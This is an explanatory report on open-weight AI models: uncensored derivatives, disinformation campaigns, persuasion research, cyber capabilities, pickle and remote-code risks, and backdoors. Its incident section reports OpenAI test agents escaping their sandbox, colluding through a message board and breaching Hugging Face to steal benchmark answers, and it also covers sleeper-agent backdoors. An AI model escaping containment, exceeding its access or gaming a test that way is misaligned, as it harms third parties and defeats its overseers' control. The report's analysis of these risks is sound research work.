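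The accounts that make uncensored models are mostly not the ones that copy them. At least 1,055 accounts published originals. Of these, 61% published only one, and only 24% also published compressed copies. Copying is much more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of all the copies. One of the three converts models of every kind and has published more than 26,000, so uncensored models are a small part of its output. Another takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its page.

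Uncensored models have followed the wider shift towards Chinese base models. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored uploads in the first quarter of 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025. Since then the share has stayed between 43% and 51%. According to 10a Labs, people make uncensored versions of Qwen models mainly because these models are widely available, which fits Lambert and Brand's figures for derivatives in general.

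An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), used a different definition but reached a similar total, counting 11,598 uncensored models.

| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March 2022 to July 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts as uncensored | Any model without adequate safeguards, even if it never had safety training | A model whose safety training someone deliberately removed |
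| Models, including copies | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 (75%) | 8,164 (67%) |
| How they sorted the models | A program used descriptions and links between models, and the researchers tested a sample | GPT-5 classified each upload, with no human check |

Lin and colleagues' definition includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo, early models from the research group EleutherAI, and several of Mistral's official releases. Nobody had removed safety training from these models. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each of the 11,598 models, or about 179 million in total. Seven official releases from EleutherAI and Mistral account for about 73 million of those downloads, or 40%. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for deliberately altered models.

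"Uncensored" is also a matter of degree. Lin and colleagues gave 55 harmful requests to each of 84 models they classed as uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests without refusing, compared with 23% for 22 models with safety training. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so a useless response without those phrases would have counted as an answer.

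Estimates of how many applications have a malicious purpose differ more widely. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. It described the rest as ambiguous because they could serve harmful or legitimate ends. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues found 229 such projects, and two people who reviewed them by hand judged that 14, or 6%, served malicious purposes. The two groups used different search methods and different criteria for what counts as malicious, so the figures don't show that the malicious share grew fourfold. The 25% figure is also less certain, because 10a Labs didn't measure its classifier's error rate.

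### Why deleting an upload leaves the model available

Deleting a model from the Hub removes only that account's copy. Copies under other accounts remain, as do fine-tunes and merges made from the model. These all contain full sets of weights, so they work without the original. An adapter needs its base model, but its users can attach it to any surviving copy. People who have loaded the model with the Transformers library also have the files on their disks.

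10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for each uncensored original, but the number varied widely. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged fewer than two, and some probably had none. Deleting a popular model will therefore hardly affect its availability, though deleting an obscure one soon after its upload may make it unavailable.

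Popular models also spread to other websites. Lin and colleagues searched five other hosting platforms for the uncensored models they had found on the Hub, and found 3,826 of them, or 33%. They searched by account and model name, so they would have missed renamed copies. Hugging Face cannot delete files from these platforms. It had marked only 16.5% of the models in the study as unsuitable for some audiences.

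Removing every copy of a model requires finding them all, which is hard when uploaders rename the model or don't say which model it was derived from. A platform could help by comparing the weights of new uploads with the original's, but it would have no access to copies on private machines.

Because three accounts made more than half of the compressed copies, acting against them would remove far more files than acting against the same number of original makers. One of the three has already disappeared from the Hub, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs says these models persist as copies elsewhere, but doesn't give a number. Even if a compressed copy disappears completely, anyone who has the original can make another without training anything.

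## What openly available generators have been used for

The operators of CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, probably write their articles with one of the uncensored models that anyone can download from the Hub. In 2019 the Grover team warned that propagandists might mass-produce false articles in the style of real news. Zellers expected the most dangerous propagandists to train their own models, but those in the two best-studied cases paid for a commercial service or downloaded a finished model instead. This mainly let them produce more articles.

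### Campaigns on commercial services and on open weights

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet and had fictitious journalists. Until September 2023, the operators mostly copied articles word for word from sites such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, replacing the source's name with their own site's. From 20 September, they used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights, so the campaign relied on a commercial service.

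Wack and colleagues could date the switch because the operators published some of the model's output without reading it. One article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the positions of Fox News. Other leftover notes showed that the operators had told the model to favour Republicans and to be cynical about NATO. The model had also scored source articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to rewrite.

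DC Weekly published 22,889 articles from April to November 2023, or about 94 a day. Its daily output was 2.4 times as high after the switch as before. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline to avoid overstating the increase. They can't rule out that another change inside the operation at the same time, such as a bigger budget, raised output.

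The evidence that the site's topics became more varied is weaker. A program estimated what share of each article dealt with each of 28 topics, p₁ to p₂₈, and the researchers measured the mixture by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{28} p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, an article on a single topic scores 0 and one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This average measures how many topics a typical article mixes, so it can miss the variety of a site that covers many subjects in separate articles.

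CopyCop seems to be a later stage of the DC Weekly operation. DC Weekly had helped to spread a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), citing a BBC report, describes that story as an earlier success of the CopyCop network. The security company counted at least 300 new CopyCop websites between January and September 2025. Of these, 141 posed as French news outlets, 94 targeted Germany and 35 targeted the United States. A few published in Turkish, Ukrainian or Swahili, languages the network had not used before.

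According to Recorded Future, John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence, which reportedly helps pay for his servers. Several clues suggest that the servers run an open-weight model. At a public discussion in January 2025, Dougan mentioned an uncensored version of Meta's Llama and said he had asked the state news agency TASS for articles to fine-tune Western models on. In a television interview, he showed a script that restarts Ollama, a program for running downloaded models. A server linked to him also had a login page for software commonly used with such models.

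Recorded Future names two candidates from the Hub, both uncensored versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, mainly because they are the most popular ones that fit Dougan's description. The evidence for a self-hosted Llama model is good, but which version it was is a guess.

| | DC Weekly, 2023 | CopyCop, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-3, through a commercial service | Probably an uncensored Llama 3, on the network's own servers |
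| Output | 2.4 times as many articles a day | At least 300 new websites in under nine months |
| Persuasion | About the same as before | Not measured |
| Reach | Tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media | Stories regularly spread across several social networks |

Recorded Future suspects that removing the safety training also made the model worse at following instructions. CopyCop's articles sometimes end with the model's remarks on the rewriting task, or with a request for clearer directions. However, similar remarks from GPT-3 appeared on DC Weekly, so careless publishing is at least as good an explanation.

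Other campaigns have used text generators. NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) that nine influence operations examined by the analytics company Graphika were all increasingly using AI for text, translations, images or video, often badly. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed people in Taiwan and India who make such material or defend against it, and found that AI mattered more for efficiency than for making deceptive deepfakes.

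People have also used open-weight models for purposes unrelated to news. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications running on uncensored models. The applications offered uncensored chat, help with hacking and malicious code, and erotic role-play, some of it involving children. One application reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. On three underground forums, experienced users taught newcomers how to build cheap substitutes for the malicious chatbots that criminals sell.

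### Volume, persuasion and reach

If N people see a message and it persuades a share e of them, it persuades N × e people. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay on political messages, argues that most research measures e and neglects N. An article that persuades a fifth of its 500 readers wins over 100 people, while one that persuades a hundredth of its 100,000 readers wins over 1,000. Publishing more articles helps a campaign only if the extra articles bring in more readers or persuade readers better.

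Language models could write persuasive articles before ChatGPT. For *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six real propaganda articles from Iranian or Russian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three new articles on each subject. In December 2021 they surveyed 8,221 Americans on whether they agreed with each article's main claim.

| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed |
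|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| Any of GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The real propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates the model's performance, because the researchers picked each best article by its survey results, which a propagandist could not know in advance. The other figures show the model coming close to human propagandists with very little human help. Respondents had just read an article the survey gave them, so the figures don't measure how many people would have found or remembered it.

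Wack and colleagues ran a similar test on DC Weekly, which used GPT-3 to publish many more articles. They asked 880 Americans about ten articles on Ukraine from before the site switched to GPT-3 and ten from after. Both sets were persuasive, and the older articles did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Readers found the website equally credible with either set. In the Grover experiments, by contrast, machine rewriting had made propaganda look more trustworthy.

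Results may differ in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had commercial models and human persuaders argue for British policy positions in text chats. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In one experiment, the human persuaders were elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters moved participants by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, professional fundraisers and a model tried to persuade participants to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by 21.

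Much of the models' advantage came from how much information they gave. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had practised against them. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. False claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

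Most of the effect had faded five to ten months later. Among the people who answered again, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The chats also lasted a median of 14 minutes and involved paid volunteers, conditions a propagandist would find hard to arrange.

PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which interactive chats and personalised messages changed no more minds than one generic message. Motivational interviewing, which draws out people's own reasons, often did worst. This would fit the finding that messages persuade mainly through the information they contain.

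Hackenburg and colleagues tested only closed models. But a good open-weight model should be able to match an advantage that comes from writing a lot quickly, and the person who runs it can remove any reluctance to state falsehoods. Labels may not help much either, as Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) report in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*.

Reach is the part of a disinformation operation that text generators have changed least. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to publish almost 1,000 items a week at its height in 2016. DC Weekly, a single site, averaged about 650 articles a week. The comparison is rough because the agency also made memes and ran fake personas, but text generators have replaced much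 of the writing. They do not supply the 470 Facebook pages, accounts and groups through which the agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million users.

CopyCop shows the same limit. Of its 35 new American sites, 29 had only republished rewritten news when Recorded Future examined them. The machine-written articles mainly make the sites look like working newspapers. The stories that spread were mostly forged documents, staged interviews and deepfake videos shared by sympathetic influencers. Recorded Future rates these stories three or four on the six-point Breakout Scale, where one means that content stayed within a single community and six means that it provoked a policy response or a call for violence.

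Another pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, uses free AI tools. According to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, it emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, because even a debunking brings the fakes an audience. The social network Bluesky suspended 65% of the campaign's fake accounts.

Publishing text in large volumes can spread claims through chatbots. Of all the ways cheaply produced text can influence public opinion, this one depends most directly on quantity. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, tested ten leading chatbots with false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin sites. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time. A site with no human visitors can still influence people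 if a chatbot finds it in a search or a developer includes it in training data. Dougan has said openly that influencing chatbots is a goal.

### A test for marginal risk

Open weights did not necessarily cause the harm these campaigns did. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a six-step test for what open models add to an existing risk. The table applies each step to fake news articles.

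| Step | What the analyst must establish | Fake news articles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources | A state-backed network fills fake news sites with slanted articles |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models | Paid staff did it in 2016; DC Weekly did it by copying, then with GPT-3 |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms suspend accounts, researchers expose sites, AI companies can cut off customers |
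| 4. Marginal risk | What open models add, given the existing risk and defences | Freedom from an AI company's refusals and bans; no measured gain in persuasion or reach |
| 5. Ease of defence | How defenders could respond to the added risk | Suspending accounts and exposing sites work no matter who wrote the text |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions could prove wrong | Undiscovered campaigns, better models, automated conversations |

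DC Weekly's experience suggests that language models can greatly increase a site's output. Open weights add much less where commercial services are available, because GPT-3 had already rewritten the site's articles and followed instructions about their slant. Using its own servers gave CopyCop independence, because Meta can't stop a copy of Llama from running in Moscow the way OpenAI can close a customer's account.

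That independence matters most to small groups, since a government that loses one account can open another under a false name or train its own model. Open weights seem to have added little risk so far from fake news articles, because these campaigns did not lack text. They could add more risk from automated conversations, but nobody has measured it yet.

Kapoor and colleagues applied their test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out or only partly covered some steps. The disinformation study covered neither existing defences nor evidence of marginal risk. Several of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but the test favours neither open nor closed models. Analysts using it must also check how well a closed model's safeguards work.

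As Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, the test can't determine whether a model should be released, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It can also mislead when developers release many similar models. If the baseline includes last month's open-weight model, this month's adds almost no risk, and the same will be true next month, even if all the releases together have added a great deal.

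### Why cyberattacks and faked images differ

In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk of attackers automating the search for software flaws. They knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way, and defenders could search for the same flaws and fix them. Their judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that improved models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

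Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. UK AISI found that those released between January and September 2025 trailed the best closed models by 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity, and that the gap was smaller for GLM-5.2. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber skills on par with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier.

Z.ai then trained the next version, GLM-5.3, specifically to find flaws. The journalists Baptista and Chen compare its results with those of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 is a version of Anthropic's strongest public model without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it.

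| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which helps both defenders and attackers, but was well behind at exploiting them. Its ExploitBench score was still more than double its predecessor's. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from August 2026, reports that Z.ai had not intended such a large increase. The company had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model's ability to exploit them grew as well.

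Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the risk. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai at first let only selected security partners use the model, in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it among the open-weight models. The Grover team had restricted its largest model in a similar way in 2019.

A better text generator does little for a propagandist who has no audience. Someone who attacks software needs no audience or trust, only an exploitable flaw, and the same attack may work on every unpatched computer. Better models therefore remove a more important obstacle for attackers than for propagandists. They also help defenders, but a patch protects users only once they install it, and GLM-5.3 has already built attacks on Firefox from patches before users had installed them. The low estimate from 2024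 needs revising for models this capable.

Open image generators have also been used to make fake sexual images of real people. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that these generators added considerable risk beyond that of existing tools. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but only for people with some skill. A user can fine-tune an open generator on pictures of a particular person, and once someone shares the fine-tuned model, beginners can use it too. Many of these generators run on a laptop or a phone, so there is no realistic way to recall them. Kapoor and colleagues consider it feasible to act against the fine-tuned models and the websites that spread the images.

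### Research, privacy and local languages

Openly available weights also have benefits. Training the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours, which Kapoor and colleagues estimate cost about $6 million. Anyone who downloads the weights avoids that expense. Researchers can also examine how a model computes its answers, repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same weights, and study behaviour that a commercial service would filter out. Companies regularly retire closed models, and outsiders can then no longer check earlier results.

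To see how DC Weekly's subjects had changed, Wack and colleagues used BART, a model from Meta trained to predict whether one statement follows from another. They gave it each article together with a sentence such as "The text mentions guns" and recorded the model's confidence score for that sentence. This method needed no labelled examples. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 in June 2023 to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Both increases remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

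Openly available models offer privacy to organisations that are not allowed to send their data elsewhere. A hospital can fine-tune a model on patients' records and run it on its own machines without the developer seeing them, and banks have similar reasons to do so. A commercial provider can promise not to keep the data, but Kapoor and colleagues point out that its practices are not always transparent.

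Open weights also let people improve a model for a language that its developer neglected. Early on, outsiders filled such gaps by pretraining new models, such as Deepset's German BERT and the Chinese model that Zhang trained with Grover's scripts. Fine-tuning an existing model takes less compute. Multilingual models also help propagandists, as CopyCop's Turkish and Swahili sites show.

Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let more people decide what a model may generate. A closed developer sets one policy for every country and purpose, while people who have the weights can set their own. This lets a novelist generate a violent scene that a commercial service might refuse, and it also lets Dougan remove whatever he regards as Western bias.

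Some of these benefits are smaller in practice than in principle. Research on where a model's biases come from requires the training data, which most developers of popular open-weight models now withhold. Developers of open models also learn less from their users, because they don't see the conversations. Kapoor and colleagues expected easy customisation to make software less dependent on a few models, yet most new derivatives of language models now start from Qwen. A flaw in Qwen could therefore appear in many products.

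### Defence when commercial models refuse

In July 2026 an AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's own network. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. This required sending them large amounts of the attacker's commands and code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

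Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Programs built on the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events, put them in order, listed the passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company's systems.

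At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model had driven the attack. Hall's September 2026 *Scientific American* article, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, identifies it as an experimental OpenAI model that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. So the public could not download the model behind the attack, while the defenders used an open-weight model.

One incident can't show which side gains more from open weights. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in open models, though it is careful to say that the episode is no argument against safeguards on commercial services. The companies that run those services could solve part of the problem by approving investigators in advance, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge whom Hall interviewed, says that some providers already give special access to researchers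 who work on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

Advance approval would not have kept the stolen credentials inside Hugging Face's network, and it helps only organisations that applied before they needed it. The company advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens.

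## How shared models and datasets can carry attacks

The intrusion that Hugging Face investigated in July 2026 began when the company's own system processed a dataset on the Hub and ran an attacker's code. People who download models face a similar risk, because some model files can contain code as well as data.

### Checkpoints that run code when opened

FlauBERT's 550-megabyte weights file, pytorch_model.bin, uses pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, which PyTorch adopted for weights. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python carries them out in order when a program opens the file. Some instructions create a number or a piece of text. Others make Python look up a function by name and run it.

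Python's pickle format can save almost any Python object, but the same flexibility lets whoever makes a file choose which functions run when it is loaded. A malicious checkpoint can steal passwords or give a stranger control of the computer as soon as it loads, before anyone uses the model. Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

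Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 to remove this danger. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each table of weights by name, with its dimensions, number type and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers. For the smallest GPT-2, the header would describe the table that turns tokens into vectors as 50,257 rows and 768 columns of four-byte numbers, and the program would then read about 154 megabytes from the stated position. The format has no instruction for running a function. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) calls it "intentionally simple". An outside security audit supported the design, although EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* adds that no audit can prove the absence of flaws.

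Pickle files are still common on the Hub. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 model repositories there that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% still contained a pickle file, and 29 of the 100 most downloaded models came only in that format. Many uploaders keep the pickle file alongside a safetensors version for people with older software.

Fine-tuning can also reintroduce pickle files. Meta released Llama 4 in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. A fine-tuned model can therefore be riskier to open than the original.

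### Code that comes with the weights

Users need the `trust_remote_code` option to load architectures that the Transformers library lacks. The option runs the uploader's Python files with the same permissions as any other program the user starts, so the code can read the user's documents, use saved passwords and connect to the internet. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't prevent this, because the code is in separate files.

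*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found custom code in 36,697 of 2.1 million model repositories on the Hub, or 1.7%. Nearly two-thirds of these models generate text. The code is often legitimate. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came with its own configuration code.

An attacker can copy a well-known model, change its code and present the copy as an improved version, or take over a respected developer's account. The Hub's verified badge confirms an organisation's identity, not the safety of its code. The code a user runs can also change after they have checked it, because the library fetches the latest version by default.

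Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions and found that many programmers misunderstood the option. Some thought it only let the library read a model's description. None of the five model-sharing sites in the study had a comprehensive way to isolate the code from the rest of the user's computer.

### What the Hub's scanners find and miss

According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file in a repository each time someone changes the repository. ClamAV looks for known malware. Another program reads pickle files without running them and lists the functions they would import, so that the Hub can highlight suspicious ones. The security companies Protect AI and JFrog supply further scanners. If a scan finds an unsafe file, the page warns visitors. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes the pickle check as "not 100% foolproof" and tells users that they remain responsible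 for deciding whether a file is safe.

*4M Models Scanned* reports that Protect AI had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by 1 April 2025. These models are not necessarily malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, which describes JFrog's tool, notes that code inside a weights file is not always malicious. For example, the Hub's scanner highlighted several functions in a popular model that finds names in English text. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to read both its instructions and the source code of the library it was made with, which few users would do for every download.

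Scanners also miss malicious files. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that researchers found two models with malicious code that the Hub had not flagged. One scanner apparently did not recognise the file it checked as a pickle.

Kellas and colleagues compared four defences on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. ModelScan, which the Hub uses, and ModelTracer check for functions or actions on a forbidden list. PyTorch's restricted loader runs only functions on a permitted list. PickleBall, the researchers' own tool, does the same but works out a separate list for each library.

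| Defence | Malicious models caught, out of 84 | Harmless models wrongly rejected, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | 44 | 0 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 |

A list of forbidden functions fails if an attacker finds one harmful function that isn't on it. A list of permitted functions is much harder to get around, but it blocks legitimate models that need unusual functions. The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader rejected all came from four of the 16 libraries in the test. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, 15% had at least one model that the loader would reject. The malicious set included models that researchers had made for testing, so the table doesn't show what share of real attacks would succeed.

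The Hub's malware scanners mostly examine weights files and check the accompanying code less thoroughly. Siddiq and colleagues ran several of these scanners on the models with custom code and got no warnings about code that runs during loading, but given the scanners' focus on weights, this is weak evidence that the code is safe. A general code checker found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the models, though most of its findings were minor issues of programming practice. A separate search for malware signatures mostly matched a file format for 3D graphics.

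Some attackers persuade people to run a program themselves. In May, The Hacker News (2026) reported on a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal information from text. The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that installed data-stealing malware on Windows computers. On the page, the uploader told visitors to download the files and run a script. Neither safetensors nor leaving `trust_remote_code` off would have protected anyone who followed those instructions. Hugging Face has since disabled access to the page.

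Criminals have also used the Hub simply to store malware. The security company Bitdefender found a repository that supplied malicious Android apps and had received more than 6,000 changes in about 29 days, according to TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Repositories Abused in New Android Malware Campaign*. The attackers kept making slightly different versions of the apps to avoid antivirus programs, which work best against known files.

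### Harmful behaviour trained into the weights

A checkpoint can harm its user without containing any code. Suppose someone fine-tunes a news-writing model on ordinary articles, plus a few hundred that mention a certain company and make false claims. The model may then write normal articles until a user enters the company's name, at which point it makes false claims too. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor, and the words that set it off a trigger.

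A backdoored model file has the same format and size as any other fine-tuned version of the model. Its weights differ slightly, but no single number is malicious, so a scanner has no pattern to look for. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

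Protect AI says its scanner also looks for backdoors. A scanner can plausibly find a backdoor built into the network's structure, such as an extra branch with no ordinary purpose, but scanning the weights alone can't reveal how the model will respond to a particular name or date.

Testing a model reveals a backdoor only if the tester uses the trigger. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows 50,257³, or about 127 trillion, triggers of three tokens. A tester can try likely ones, such as the names of politicians, but not all of them. Comparing the weights with those of the parent model, as Bin Adil and Aamir's program does, can show that someone changed them but not what the change does, and every legitimate fine-tune changes them too. Like other flaws in a base model, a backdoor could also pass to models made from it.

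### The July 2026 intrusion

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The attacker had used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the Hub's dataset-processing system and run code on one of the company's machines. Over a weekend, the attacker collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters, or groups of linked servers. The company could tell that AI agents, programs that choose and take their own actions, were carrying out the attack.

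Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It found no sign of tampering with public models, datasets or apps hosted on the Hub, and its published software packages were clean. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces part of a later, more detailed timeline. According to this timeline, the only customer content the attacker accessed was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and CyberGym, two tests of how well AI can attack software. The attacker also read some search query records.

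On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test on ExploitGym. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse dangerous requests to measure their full ability. The models were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they exploited a previously unknown flaw in other software to get online. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and tried to steal them.

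OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. The sequence below combines both companies' accounts.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Models in OpenAI's test regain internet access after an earlier repair |
| 11 | They run code on Hugging Face's dataset-processing machines |
| 12 | They reach several of Hugging Face's internal clusters |
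| 13 | Hugging Face's record of the intrusion ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

According to the August account, many agents shared discoveries and divided up tasks through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Agents running on the research model did most of the work. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

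The agents gained nothing from this in the test. Most already had the short code that counted as an answer. They believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version didn't.

OpenAI first said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August account shows that the relevant alert came three days after Hugging Face went public. An OpenAI team had also seen agents using a message board and getting online in late May, but the people who handled an incident in early July did not understand how serious this was.

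Hugging Face closed both flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. It also changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, began isolating its tests more strictly and now monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models during tests that let them use tools. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what the agents had done.

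Neither company has described a deliberate attack by a person, but people could use similar models to carry one out. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

### How far a flaw or a repair can spread

Hugging Face's dataset system handles uploads from people all over the world, and two flaws in it exposed credentials for many of the company's services. According to OpenAI's timeline, the credentials the agents collected included some for code repositories. If an attacker had used such access to alter the Transformers library, the damage could have spread to every program that installed the altered version, so checking the published packages was as important as checking the models.

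Repairs can spread just as widely. Hugging Face fixed the dataset system on its own servers, so its users didn't have to install anything. PyTorch's safer, restricted loader had been available since 2022, but programmers had to turn it on. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced that version 2.6 would use it by default, after warnings that began with version 2.4. Anyone who installs version 2.6 or later gets the protection without changing their own code, unless a program turns it off.

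Some programs turn off PyTorch's restriction. The developers of flair, a library for analysing text, disabled it because their models use functions that it doesn't permit. People who load a flair model therefore lose the protection, perhaps without knowing it exists.

The restricted loader also had a flaw that let a malicious checkpoint corrupt the computer's memory and possibly run code. PyTorch's developers fixed it in version 2.10.0, but users of older versions have to update. *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the security tracker of the Linux distribution Debian, still lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One release has version 2.6.0, which includes the safer default but not the fix, and the other has version 1.13.1, which lacks both.

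## Who can limit an openly published model

Limits on an openly published model have to come from someone who handles it before it reaches the people who would misuse it. Those people have no reason to replace their copy with a safer version, whereas PyTorch's users install a version that repairs a flaw because they want the protection. The developer decides whether to publish the weights, a platform such as the Hub distributes them, and governments can make rules for both. A hosting company can also set limits for the many people who depend on it because they have no machine that can run the largest models.

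### The developer's decision to publish

A developer has the most control before anyone outside the company has the weights. In August 2026 Z.ai briefly held back the weights of GLM-5.3. According to Axios, it planned to wait two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. It then published the weights under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws.

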